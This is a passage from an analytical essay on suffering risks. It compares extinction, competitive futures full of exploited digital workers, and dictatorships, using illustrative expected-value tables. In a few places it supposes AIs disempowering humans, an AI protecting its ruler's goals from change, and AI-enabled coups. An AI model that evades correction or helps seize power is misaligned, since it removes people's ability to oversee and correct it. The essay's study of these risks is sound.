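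In the 60/40 example, suppose that people would recognise half of the bad futures in time and raise their value to zero. The expected value of survival then rises from +0.2 to 0.6 − 0.2 = +0.4, and extinction is better only if suffering counts more than three times as much as happiness. If people could correct every bad future, survival would be better however heavily suffering was weighted.

But in a competitive future, nobody can make the correction. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* points out that in futures with astronomical suffering, ordinary human values usually no longer determine what happens. AIs may have disempowered humans, or settlements may be too far apart to coordinate. People could understand what was wrong and still be unable to stop it, because any group that stopped exploiting its workers would fall behind. Option value is therefore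 greatest in futures where careful, powerful people are in charge, which are also the futures least likely to go badly wrong.

Tomasik adds that people who have the power to choose may choose badly. He expects that if someone discovered a vast new source of computing power, most people would use it to run many more minds, some of which might suffer terribly.

These replies don't remove option value altogether. Competition isn't locked in yet, so surviving the next few decades preserves the chance to prevent it from becoming permanent. But that chance is valuable only if people use it, and the option value argument gives no reason to expect they will.

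### What people think

Ordinary intuitions don't match any of these theories very well. In experiments by Mogensen, Caviola and others, people without philosophical training compared possible populations. They tended to approve of adding people whose lives weren't worth living if this raised average welfare, even when the added lives were close to the worst suffering imaginable.

When the researchers asked about this in the abstract, participants tended to rate it as mildly bad, with an average answer of 3.31 on a scale from 1 (very bad) to 7 (very good), where 4 is neutral. People's answers seem to depend a lot on how the question is asked, so surveys like this are weak evidence about which moral view is right.

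The Center on Long-Term Risk also reports that many people think each extra miserable life is just as bad however many there are already, but each extra happy life adds less value than the one before. Suppose the value of happy lives grows with the square root of their number, and there is one miserable life, valued at −1, for every hundred happy ones. A hundred happy lives are worth +10, so the total is +9. With 10,000 happy lives the total is 100 − 100 = 0, and with a million it is 1,000 − 10,000 = −9,000. Someone with these intuitions would think a small society of this kind was well worth having, but a galaxy full of it would be worse than extinction.

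Evidence about how people compare extinction with bad survival is more indirect. In a survey that Sotala and Gloor cite, most hospital patients rated some conditions as worse than death, but they were judging their own lives. A person who would rather die than depend on a feeding tube might still want humanity to continue through very hard times.

### Why not promote extinction?

Suffering-focused writers often think an empty universe would be better than the future they expect, but they argue strongly against trying to bring one about, partly for practical reasons. Tomasik expects that some people would keep developing AI and settling space whatever their opponents did, and that those people would end up with most of the world's power.

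Extinction would also be very hard to achieve peacefully. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, mention the founder of the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, who accepts that he will fail because his plan needs everyone to stop having children, even by accident. Any realistic attempt would involve something like war or engineered disease, which could make a long, miserable future more likely, for instance by leaving traumatised survivors under brutal governments.

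Kowalczyk and Venkatesh add that it is better to turn a miserable future into a good one than into an empty one. In the 60/40 example, moving 10 percentage points of probability from the −1 future to extinction raises the expected value from +0.2 to +0.3, while moving them to the +1 future raises it to +0.4. They argue that the second change is better however risk-averse someone is. A strict negative utilitarian would be indifferent between the two changes if the good future contained no suffering, and would prefer extinction if it contained any, but would still have to consider which change was easier to make.

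Tomasik's main argument is for compromise. People who want to settle space far outnumber those who care mainly about suffering, so suffering reducers have only a tiny chance of complete victory if they fight settlement. They have a better chance of partial success through a bargain in which they accept space settlement and its supporters take stronger precautions against suffering. If one group would spend $1 million promoting settlement and another $1 million opposing it, their efforts might cancel out. They could instead spend the $2 million on detecting suffering in digital workers, which both would value.

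Tomasik compares the situation to a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which the most successful strategies tend to be those that never betray first. Open hostility could also make people dislike the idea of reducing suffering. He thinks there is about a 30 per cent chance that technological development will prevent more suffering than it causes, so successfully opposing it might make things worse.

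Sotala and Gloor propose looking for measures that reduce the risk of either extinction or astronomical suffering without increasing the other, or that reduce both. The Center on Long-Term Risk's suggestions include designing AI systems less prone to destructive conflict and helping AI companies coordinate. Thomas likewise concludes that a great many moral views support reducing the number and severity of bad future lives.

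The two sides may still disagree about how much to spend on preventing s-risks. The Center on Long-Term Risk accepts that the worst s-risks seem much less likely than human extinction, so people who expect a happy future have less reason to make them a priority. A bargain could therefore focus on precautions that require little sacrifice from the optimists, such as checking whether digital workers suffer before anyone makes a trillion copies. But if supporters of space settlement showed no interest in reducing suffering, Tomasik thinks its opponents should stop cooperating until they did.

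## Is a competitive future worse than an enforced dystopia?

A competitive future could be worse than extinction but still better than an enforced dystopia, in which some people impose a terrible arrangement on everyone else. In its guide *S-risks*, the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours gives a permanent totalitarian dictatorship as a possible outcome worse than extinction, though it guesses that such outcomes are much less likely than extinction.

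The table compares an enforced dystopia whose rulers control the whole civilisation with a competitive future in which nobody does.

| | Enforced dystopia | Competitive future |
|---|---|---|
| Does anyone want the suffering? | The rulers might | Hardly anyone, apart from spiteful agents |
| How far does it spread? | As far as the rulers like | Wherever it pays |
| Are there threats and wars? | Rulers threaten their subjects, but have no rivals to fight | Rivals threaten and fight each other |
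| Can anyone stop it? | The rulers can | Nobody can |
| Do objectors have any influence? | Only if the rulers allow it | As much as their resources will buy |

Rulers who control everything can spread torture everywhere or end it everywhere, so a lot depends on what they want.

### Rulers who want people to suffer

In *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, Althaus and Baumann (2020) call people "malevolent" if they have very high levels of traits such as narcissism, psychopathy and sadism. Stalin gave detailed instructions for torturing his victims. Hitler had a film made of the slow hanging of the men who plotted to kill him in 1944, and according to his minister Albert Speer, he watched it again and again. In Althaus and Baumann's worst case, a ruler like this has an obedient, highly capable AI and lives forever as an upload, with nobody left to restrain the ruler's sadism.

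A company has no reason to hurt a worker further when extra pain no longer produces extra work, and someone making a threat can stop when the target gives in. A sadist has no such reason to stop, but one who enjoys watching the pain may want only a limited number of victims. A ruler who watched a different victim every hour for a million years would torture about nine billion people. That would be horrific, but nine billion is a tiny fraction of the 10^25 minds that computers around a single star might run.

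Fanatical rulers may punish people without limit. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* describes fanatics as people who are absolutely certain of their beliefs, divide humanity into a sacred "us" and an evil "them", and will use any means to win. Most people think wrongdoers deserve some suffering, but they want to punish only a few people, and not forever. Fanatics may drop both restrictions. If a ruler who governed a trillion digital minds thought 1 per cent of them deserved eternal torment, ten billion would suffer for as long as the regime lasted.

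The same essay reports a survey on eternal punishment in six countries. It counted people as concerning only if they gave three answers:

- They agreed that if hell didn't exist, we should create it to punish all evil people.
- They said the most evil people should suffer unbearable pain forever.
- They said at least 1 per cent of humanity deserves this.

Between 11 and 14 per cent of participants in the United States, Britain and Pakistan met all three conditions, as did 19 to 25 per cent in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey. These alarming figures are weak evidence of what anyone would do with real power, because the participants came from online panels that don't represent their countries, and many gave inconsistent answers. The analysis also left out almost two thirds of the 3,082 people who took part because they didn't meet its inclusion criteria. According to the essay, no serious theologian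 is known to have proposed building a hell, and most would probably consider the idea blasphemous.

History doesn't show that absolute rulers are usually sadists. Althaus and Baumann admit that historians may look harder for cruelty in leaders who did great harm. They also name people who rose to power in fairly autocratic systems and governed relatively well, including Atatürk, Lee Kuan Yew and Gorbachev, a later leader of Stalin's party.

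If a world ruler turned out to be a sadist, people could not end or escape the regime in the usual ways. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, points out that when one country goes badly wrong, others may invade or overtake it, its people may leave, and its reformers can copy better-run societies. None of this can happen to a singleton, because "all the eggs are in one basket". Foreign armies brought down the Nazis and the Khmer Rouge, and Stalin and Mao ruled until they died. A world ruler would face no foreign armies and might never die.

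### Ending the suffering with one decision

The case that competition is worse starts with rulers who are indifferent to suffering. Suppose a kinder design for digital workers would reduce output by 2 per cent. A ruler without rivals who adopted it would be 2 per cent poorer but still own everything. A competitor that gave up 2 percentage points of growth would gradually lose its share of the economy to owners who didn't.

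Bostrom argues that a local power can't solve this by reforming its own territory, because selection then operates between territories. He adds that a power may cut its spending on welfare before its rivals overtake it, because it expects them to. A singleton has no rivals, so it could tax harmful practices and subsidise better ones without falling behind.

A single ruler could also relent or be replaced by a kinder successor. If the chance of this were 1 per cent each century, the suffering would last 10,000 years on average, and the chance of it lasting 100,000 years would be about 0.004 per cent (0.99^1000). If one owner in a competitive future relented, only that owner's workers would benefit, and a rival would probably take over the business.

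But that 1 per cent could really be zero. According to *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection*, fanatical ideologies forbid people to question them, and some malevolent people might still endorse their own cruelty after thinking it over. The Center on Long-Term Risk points out that an advanced AI built to carry out the ruler's wishes would also tend to protect those goals from change. It might keep the torture going after a human ruler would have stopped.

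Tomasik reports Caspar Oesterheld's suggestion that a single AI in control of Earth could still worry about competition from aliens. It might then rush to build more powerful successors without checking that they shared its goals, and its original values could be lost. If the AI feared an alien attack, it might also decide that it couldn't risk using kinder workers. Bostrom's definition of a singleton allows for this, since a world government doesn't count as one if aliens are within reach. The problem disappears if there are no aliens nearby and the AI knows it, whereas competitors on Earth know that their rivals exist.

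### A numerical comparison

Suppose, using illustrative numbers, that an enforced dystopia has a 90 per cent chance of rulers who merely neglect and exploit people, for a total value of −1, and a 10 per cent chance of a sadistic ruler, for a value of −100. A competitive future has a 95 per cent chance of ordinary exploitation, with a value of −5 because any competitor that reduced it would fall behind. It has a 5 per cent chance that rivals carry out threats on an enormous scale, for a value of −100.

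| Future | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Enforced, 10% chance of a sadist | 0.90 × (−1) + 0.10 × (−100) | −10.9 |
| Competitive | 0.95 × (−5) + 0.05 × (−100) | −9.75 |
| Enforced, 8% chance of a sadist | 0.92 × (−1) + 0.08 × (−100) | −8.92 |

With a 10 per cent chance of a sadist, the enforced dystopia is worse overall, although nine times out of ten it is better than a competitive future that avoids the worst case. The two futures are equally bad when the chance of a sadist is about 8.8 per cent, and at 8 per cent the competitive future is worse. The ranking is just as sensitive to the chance of massive executed threats. If that chance rises from 5 to 7 per cent, the value of the competitive future falls to −11.65, which is below that of the enforced dystopia even with a 10 per cent chance of a sadist.

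Someone who is averse to risk will be more afraid of the sadist. Squaring the probability of avoiding the worst outcome, as in the earlier example of a cautious person, gives

enforced: −100 + 99 × 0.90² ≈ −19.8

competitive: −100 + 95 × 0.95² ≈ −14.3

For this person, the enforced dystopia would be the better of the two only if the chance of a sadist were below about 7 per cent.

Nobody has a good estimate of that chance. According to the fanaticism essay, only three authoritarian states are clearly fanatical (Iran, North Korea and Afghanistan), which together have about 2 per cent of the world's people and 0.5 per cent of its economic output. If power over advanced AI followed today's distribution of wealth, the chance of a fanatical world ruler would be well below 8.8 per cent. But most fanatics who have governed countries took power through coups or revolutions, so fanatics' current wealth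 may be a poor guide to their chance of ruling. According to the essay, fanatical and malevolent people may also be only somewhat more likely than others to attempt coups, partly because AI could make a coup possible with little violence.

### Can objectors pay for mercy?

People who care about suffering may have more influence in a competitive future than under a dictator, because they may own something that others want. *Gains from Trade through Compromise* (Tomasik 2013) describes two equally strong movements racing to control the first AGI. One wants to preserve wild ecosystems, and the other wants to end the suffering of wild animals, even if most habitats disappear. Each values total victory at 100 and has a 50 per cent chance of it, so each has an expected value of 50. They could instead agree to keep some of every species but remove the animals that the first movement cares about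 least, such as many of the insects. If both sides considered this 60 per cent as good as winning, each would get 60 for certain.

Tomasik also imagines campaigners who want to ban a training algorithm that works extremely well but makes robots suffer. They settle for a rule that lets a company use it only after convincing an ethics committee of a clear need. The company can still use the algorithm where it is most valuable, and most of the suffering stops.

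Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025), in *Convergence and Compromise*, expect that a minority who cared about digital minds could use such bargains to greatly improve those minds' welfare, provided that the improvements were cheap. Suppose that switching every digital worker to a kinder design would cost 2 per cent of all income. A group with 5 per cent of all income could pay for the switch with 40 per cent of its income. If a dictator had confiscated the group's property, it could only ask the dictator to make the switch.

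This works only with owners willing to sell. Someone who regards punishing the wicked as a sacred duty may take offence at an offer of money. Some agents also prefer to gamble, because doubling their resources more than doubles what they achieve. Tomasik's example is an agent that values a giant brain by the square of its size. A 50 per cent chance of all the matter M is worth M²/2, while half the matter for certain is worth only M²/4, so the agent would rather fight for all of it.

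Even if a million buyers all want digital workers to be happy, each may also prefer to let the others pay for it. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal for whether we get a good future* (2026) illustrates this problem with a million people who each own a distant galaxy. They can fill it with simulations of themselves or with something that everyone values, such as flourishing civilisations. Each person values simulations of themselves a thousand times as much per unit of resources, so each chooses simulations when acting alone. If they all agree to build the shared good instead, each gets a million galaxies of something they value a thousandth as much, which makes them a thousand times better off.

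In a version with 10 billion people and $100 trillion to spend, Forethought calculates how much goes to the shared good:

| Who holds the resources | Spending on the shared good |
|---|---|
| One ruler | $0 |
| 10 billion people who can't coordinate | $0 |
| 10 billion people who can | $99 trillion |

Dividing power among many people helps here only if they can act together, and in a competitive future they mostly can't. Forethought doubts that voluntary contracts would solve the problem, since anyone can refuse to sign and still benefit. It prefers widely shared power with a government that can collect taxes, and warns against worlds with millions of independent states.

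Dividing power can even make things worse. Suppose there are 100 units of resources, and each person wants one unit for personal use before spending anything on the shared good. A single ruler takes one unit and has 99 left for the shared good. If a hundred people have one unit each and can't coordinate, they each use their unit themselves and nothing is left. This result depends on the ruler's personal wants running out, because a ruler who always wanted more copies of himself would spend all 100 units on them.

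### Two tests of the argument from trade

An agent that offers resources in exchange for mercy shows everyone what it fears, so the offer can attract threats. Moorhouse and MacAskill worry that people with good values may be less willing to threaten others and could therefore lose most of their resources to extortion, even if nobody carries out a threat. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* warns that if nobody prevents threats, the future could "even end up worse than nothing".

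Optimised suffering could be produced so efficiently that executed threats using only 0.1 per cent of all resources might cancel everything the buyers had gained for workers. Forethought doesn't expect threats to leave people worse off overall, by their own standards, when better coordination also helps them achieve their goals. But it accepts that people who mainly want to prevent suffering face more of the risk and get less of the benefit.

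The other problem is that competition shrinks generous buyers' share of income. Suppose a group starts with 5 per cent of all income, spends 40 per cent of its earnings on kinder workers and grows by 6 per cent per period, while everyone else reinvests all their income and grows by 10 per cent. After 50 periods, the group's share of income has fallen to about 0.8 per cent, and 40 per cent of that covers only about 16 per cent of the cost of kinder workers.

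The argument from trade is still fairly strong for suffering that benefits nobody, because buyers need to pay only once to remove it. It is much weaker for suffering that raises output, because buyers would have to make up for the lost output in every period.

Distance makes such deals harder to enforce. Tomasik asks what would stop settlers in a distant galaxy from destroying the inspectors sent to check their compliance. He suggests that every settlement could include members of each faction, who would watch one another, or that everyone could agree on terms before the first ships left. Even then, he doubts that such complex minds could keep the same goals for billions of years.

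### Rival tyrannies

Some futures combine rivalry with tyranny. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* considers it plausible that fanatics will permanently control a small part of the universe while other powers hold the rest. It cites a forecast on the prediction site Metaculus that gives a 74 per cent chance that advanced AI will arrive in a world with several leading powers. Bostrom thought in 2005 that a singleton, a single power in control of the world, would probably form eventually. The forecast and Bostrom could both be right, since one of the leading powers might later defeat or absorb the others.

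The other powers might leave a fanatical regime alone. North Korea has an economy of only about $30 billion, but its weapons make an invasion extremely dangerous. Outsiders may also believe they have no right to interfere, or doubt that the regime's digital prisoners can feel anything.

Even a small tyranny could make the whole future net-negative, since 1 per cent of people with a welfare of −100 would slightly outweigh everyone else at +1. But if a fanatical ruler put everyone at −100, the average would be −100, so borders that contain a tyranny prevent most of the harm.

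Rivalry could also limit cruelty. A regime that spends a lot of its resources on torturing people for no practical reason will grow more slowly than one that doesn't, and so will a regime that spends them on making people happy. Nazi Germany drove out many of its best scientists, some of whom went on to help its enemies. So if conquest is easy, competition tends to eliminate both generous regimes and needlessly cruel ones, and cruelty survives mainly where it is useful. If defence is easy, both kind communities and tyrants can ignore their competitors.

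Rival tyrannies also bring back war and extortion. Fanatics' threats may be easier to believe than their promises, because people know how much fanatics hate them. A peaceful neighbour may therefore believe a fanatical regime's threat to torture digital minds but doubt that the regime would keep any deal to stop.

### A cartel of AI owners

Suppose five companies own all the advanced AI and agree not to compete. Bostrom counts a stable alliance of leading powers as a singleton, so the agreement could end the competitive future. If the companies used their power to keep everyone else in misery, the result would be an enforced dystopia.

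A cartel could ban the use of suffering workers without putting any member at a disadvantage to the others. But if the cartel has five members, each with a veto and an independent 80 per cent chance of agreeing, the ban has only a 33 per cent chance of passing (0.8^5), compared with 80 per cent under a single ruler with the same attitude.

The veto also protects against the worst case. If each member has an independent 10 per cent chance of being a sadist, the chance that all five would approve of torture everywhere is 0.001 per cent. These chances probably aren't independent, because people who fight their way to the top of the same industry may have similar characters. A sadistic member might also torture people on its own computers without the others' approval, so the cartel would need the power to inspect its members.

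A cartel is less promising for outsiders who object. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that when only a few people have power, good values are less likely to be represented among them, and everyone else has little to bargain with. They prefer a future with many groups that can trade, but warn that uncontrolled evolution and threats that are carried out could ruin it.

The fanaticism essay recommends preventing AI-enabled coups and keeping advanced AI out of the hands of fanatical and malevolent people. It points out that an AI that does exactly what its owner wants is no protection if the owner is someone like Stalin. These measures make an enforced dystopia less likely, but they could make a competitive future more likely if they leave dozens of rivals with no way to make binding agreements. A democratic world government, which Bostrom also counts as a singleton, would avoid both problems as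 long as it stayed democratic.
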